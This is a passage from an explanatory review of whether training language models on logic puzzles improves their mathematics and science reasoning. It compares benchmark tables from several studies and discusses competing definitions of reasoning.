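Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleClone*, turned 86 puzzles into templates and generated 83,657 variants. They used these to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately. One learned to reproduce 3,574 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written, including the reasoning. The other practised on about 74,000 puzzles by reinforcement learning.

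| Correct (%) | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleClone | 14.4 | 56.2 | 47.7 |
| SATBench (logic) | 52.8 | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| BBEH-mini (mixed reasoning) | 11.3 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.5 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

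The last five rows are mathematics tests. Copying solutions improved scores on all five, but reinforcement learning lowered scores on two. The paper's summary describes consistent improvements on all seven outside benchmarks, but this isn't true of either method alone.

Some of the larger gains come from very few questions. The rise from 52.5% to 65.0% on the AMC, an American school competition, came from five more correct answers out of 40. On each year's AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The rise on MATH500 is smaller but more reliable, because it came from 30 more correct answers out of 500.

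The puzzles may also not have caused the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 is much better at mathematics than the model trained to copy its solutions, and those solutions show how to set out a long argument and check it. Copying 3,574 of its solutions to chemistry problems might have helped just as much. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model had to find its own solutions, but the gains in mathematics were smaller. Some of the original 86 puzzles also came from school mathematics competitions, so the AMC was not very different from them.

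### Training on puzzles alone

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, kept mathematics out of the extra training altogether. They took a version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters and trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle. They then gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right:

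| Stage | Mathematics problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16 |
| After copying a DeepSeek model's puzzle solutions | 23 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29 |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36 |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the model in the second row. The first seven-point gain may again come partly from imitating a stronger model, but the later gains came from the model's own practice on puzzles.

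The researchers used a classifier to label each passage of the model's written reasoning and find out what had changed. Before training, its answers to the mathematics problems contained almost no checking, tentative guesses or backtracking. After it had copied the puzzle solutions, an average answer contained four passages of checking and two of tentative guesses. Reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of calculation and checking, but it cut backtracking by 80%. With the bonus, which was meant to prevent this loss, the model guessed and backtracked more and solved more problems.

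This is some of the best evidence that models can learn habits from puzzles that are useful elsewhere. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics in its original training, and apparently got better at using it. But the gain was much smaller when the model had only one attempt, as it would for most users. On another set of 123 competition problems, the reinforcement learning with the bonus raised the score only from 46.3% to 49.6%.

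The experiment also had no comparison with another subject. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, provide one. They trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject, and tested each copy on all four subjects:

| Gain in percentage points after training on | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Knights and Knaves | *Enigmata* puzzles |
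|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| *Enigmata* puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on puzzles improved mathematics scores by 18.2 points, but training on science questions improved them by 20.8, so the puzzle result is weaker evidence of transfer than it would be alone. The 2.6-point difference is probably noise, since the four copies of the model already differed by up to 5.4 points on MATH500 at the first step of training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that practice in any subject helped it to use that knowledge. It was also a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to answer questions, so it may simply have learned to finish its answers in the required form.

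Training on puzzles improved science scores by twice as much as training on mathematics did. These results come from one small model, and a stronger model that already answers questions well might respond differently.

In another test, when a model trained on *Enigmata* puzzles after mathematics, its mathematics score was 4.0 points lower than it was after training on mathematics alone. Training on the puzzles first left the score 3.1 points lower. Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles instead changed it by less than a point in either order.

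### When the puzzle score rises alone

The table from Yang and colleagues also shows that a high score on one kind of logic puzzle can fail to predict reasoning on other puzzles. The model trained on Knights and Knaves scored 97.7% on new puzzles of that kind, but only 6.2% on the *Enigmata* puzzles.

*PuzzleClone* has a milder version of the same problem. Training the model to copy solutions raised its score by 41.8 points on the test puzzles and by 6.0 points on MATH500. The training and test puzzles came from the same 86 templates, so the first gain partly reflects familiarity with those templates.

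Puzzle scores may be a reasonable guide to how models compare on other reasoning tasks if the models have had little training on the puzzle, but a poor one once some developers have trained their models on it. Comparing a model with an earlier version can mislead in the same way, because the new version may have been trained on many more puzzles.

### Three views of what counts as reasoning

Researchers who disagree about long puzzles often define reasoning differently. The AI-generated proofs of late 2026, such as the proof that VP ≠ VNP and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are a useful test of these definitions because they solved problems that nobody had solved before.

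"The Illusion of Thinking", Apple's study of long puzzles, treats exact execution as part of reasoning, as does Marcus. By that standard, a model that knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi but makes a wrong move has failed. The proofs don't refute this view, because every step of a proof must be correct, so the systems that found them did produce long, exact arguments. But those systems may have needed many attempts or help from checking programs, and a finished proof doesn't show how reliable a single attempt would be.

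We don't know whether the systems that produced the proofs can solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, because we have no puzzle scores for them. The proofs therefore don't show that a system can reason well in mathematics while failing at such puzzles. Some of the strongest public models made few mistakes in 1,000-digit sums, so models that are good at mathematics may well also be good at carrying out long procedures.

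Others think that reasoning means choosing a method, and that a model should leave the execution to tools. Chan takes a similar view, arguing that a model understands the Tower of Hanoi if it can write a program for it. The proofs partly support this view, since solving an open problem requires an approach that nobody had made work. But mathematicians often find an approach by working through a case exactly and seeing where it fails, so choosing a method is hard to separate from executing it.

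*SAT-RL* shows how an evaluator could measure the choice of method more directly. It trains models to translate logic problems into formulas and pass them to a solver. In one example, the problem is to count the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes that hold 4 or 6. The model has to write 4*x* + 6*y* = 50, where *x* and *y* are non-negative whole numbers, and the solver then finds the four solutions.

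During training, *SAT-RL* rewards a correct answer and, separately, a formula that is logically equivalent to the right one. A test could also score the answer and the formula separately. A model that writes the right formula but has no solver might still get the answer wrong, which would be a failure of execution alone. A model with a solver still has to write the formula exactly, because if it leaves out one condition, the solver will solve a different problem.

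A third possibility is that reasoning is several separable abilities, such as finding a method, keeping track of a state and noticing mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues separated two of these in their million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi, where they gave the model the strategy and tested only whether it could carry it out. The wide range of correlations that Kearns found fits this view, and so does the Knights and Knaves model's very poor performance on other puzzles. The results from Desai and colleagues seem to count against it, but separate abilities can still improve together as models get larger.

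This view fits the existing evidence best, though much of that evidence comes from small models. The proofs are compatible with it, but almost any mix of successes and failures would be too. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to name the abilities in advance and predict which tasks depend on each. They could then test one system on open-ended mathematics and on the same long puzzles with and without tools, and check whether the results match the predictions.

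### What a failure shows and what a success shows

One success can disprove the claim that a model can't do something, as long as the model didn't copy the answer. The proof that VP ≠ VNP is such a success, but it doesn't show how often the system would solve other open problems, or whether it would solve an ordinary logic puzzle every time.

Solving a puzzle is also weaker evidence of reasoning elsewhere when the system was built or trained for that puzzle, as the specialised Sudoku networks were. For a general model, an evaluator can check whether high scores on unfamiliar puzzles are associated with success on other tasks.

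Failures on these tasks can disprove claims that a model is reliable. A model that gets 5 of 100 routine sums wrong isn't safe to use for payroll without a check, whatever else it can do. This is true whether it misunderstood addition or lost its place.

The cause of a failure matters much more if someone wants to conclude that the model can't reason. Suppose a model fails a Sudoku when it has to write the answer as 81 characters. If it solves the same puzzle when it can label the rows, the failure came from the format. If it succeeds only when a program executes its plan, it had a usable method but failed to carry it out. If it can't find a first deduction even with clear formatting, plenty of tokens and a working tool, that is good evidence that it lacks a method for that puzzle. Extending the conclusion to medicine or programming would take a separate study, preferably one that compares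 models of similar size and training.
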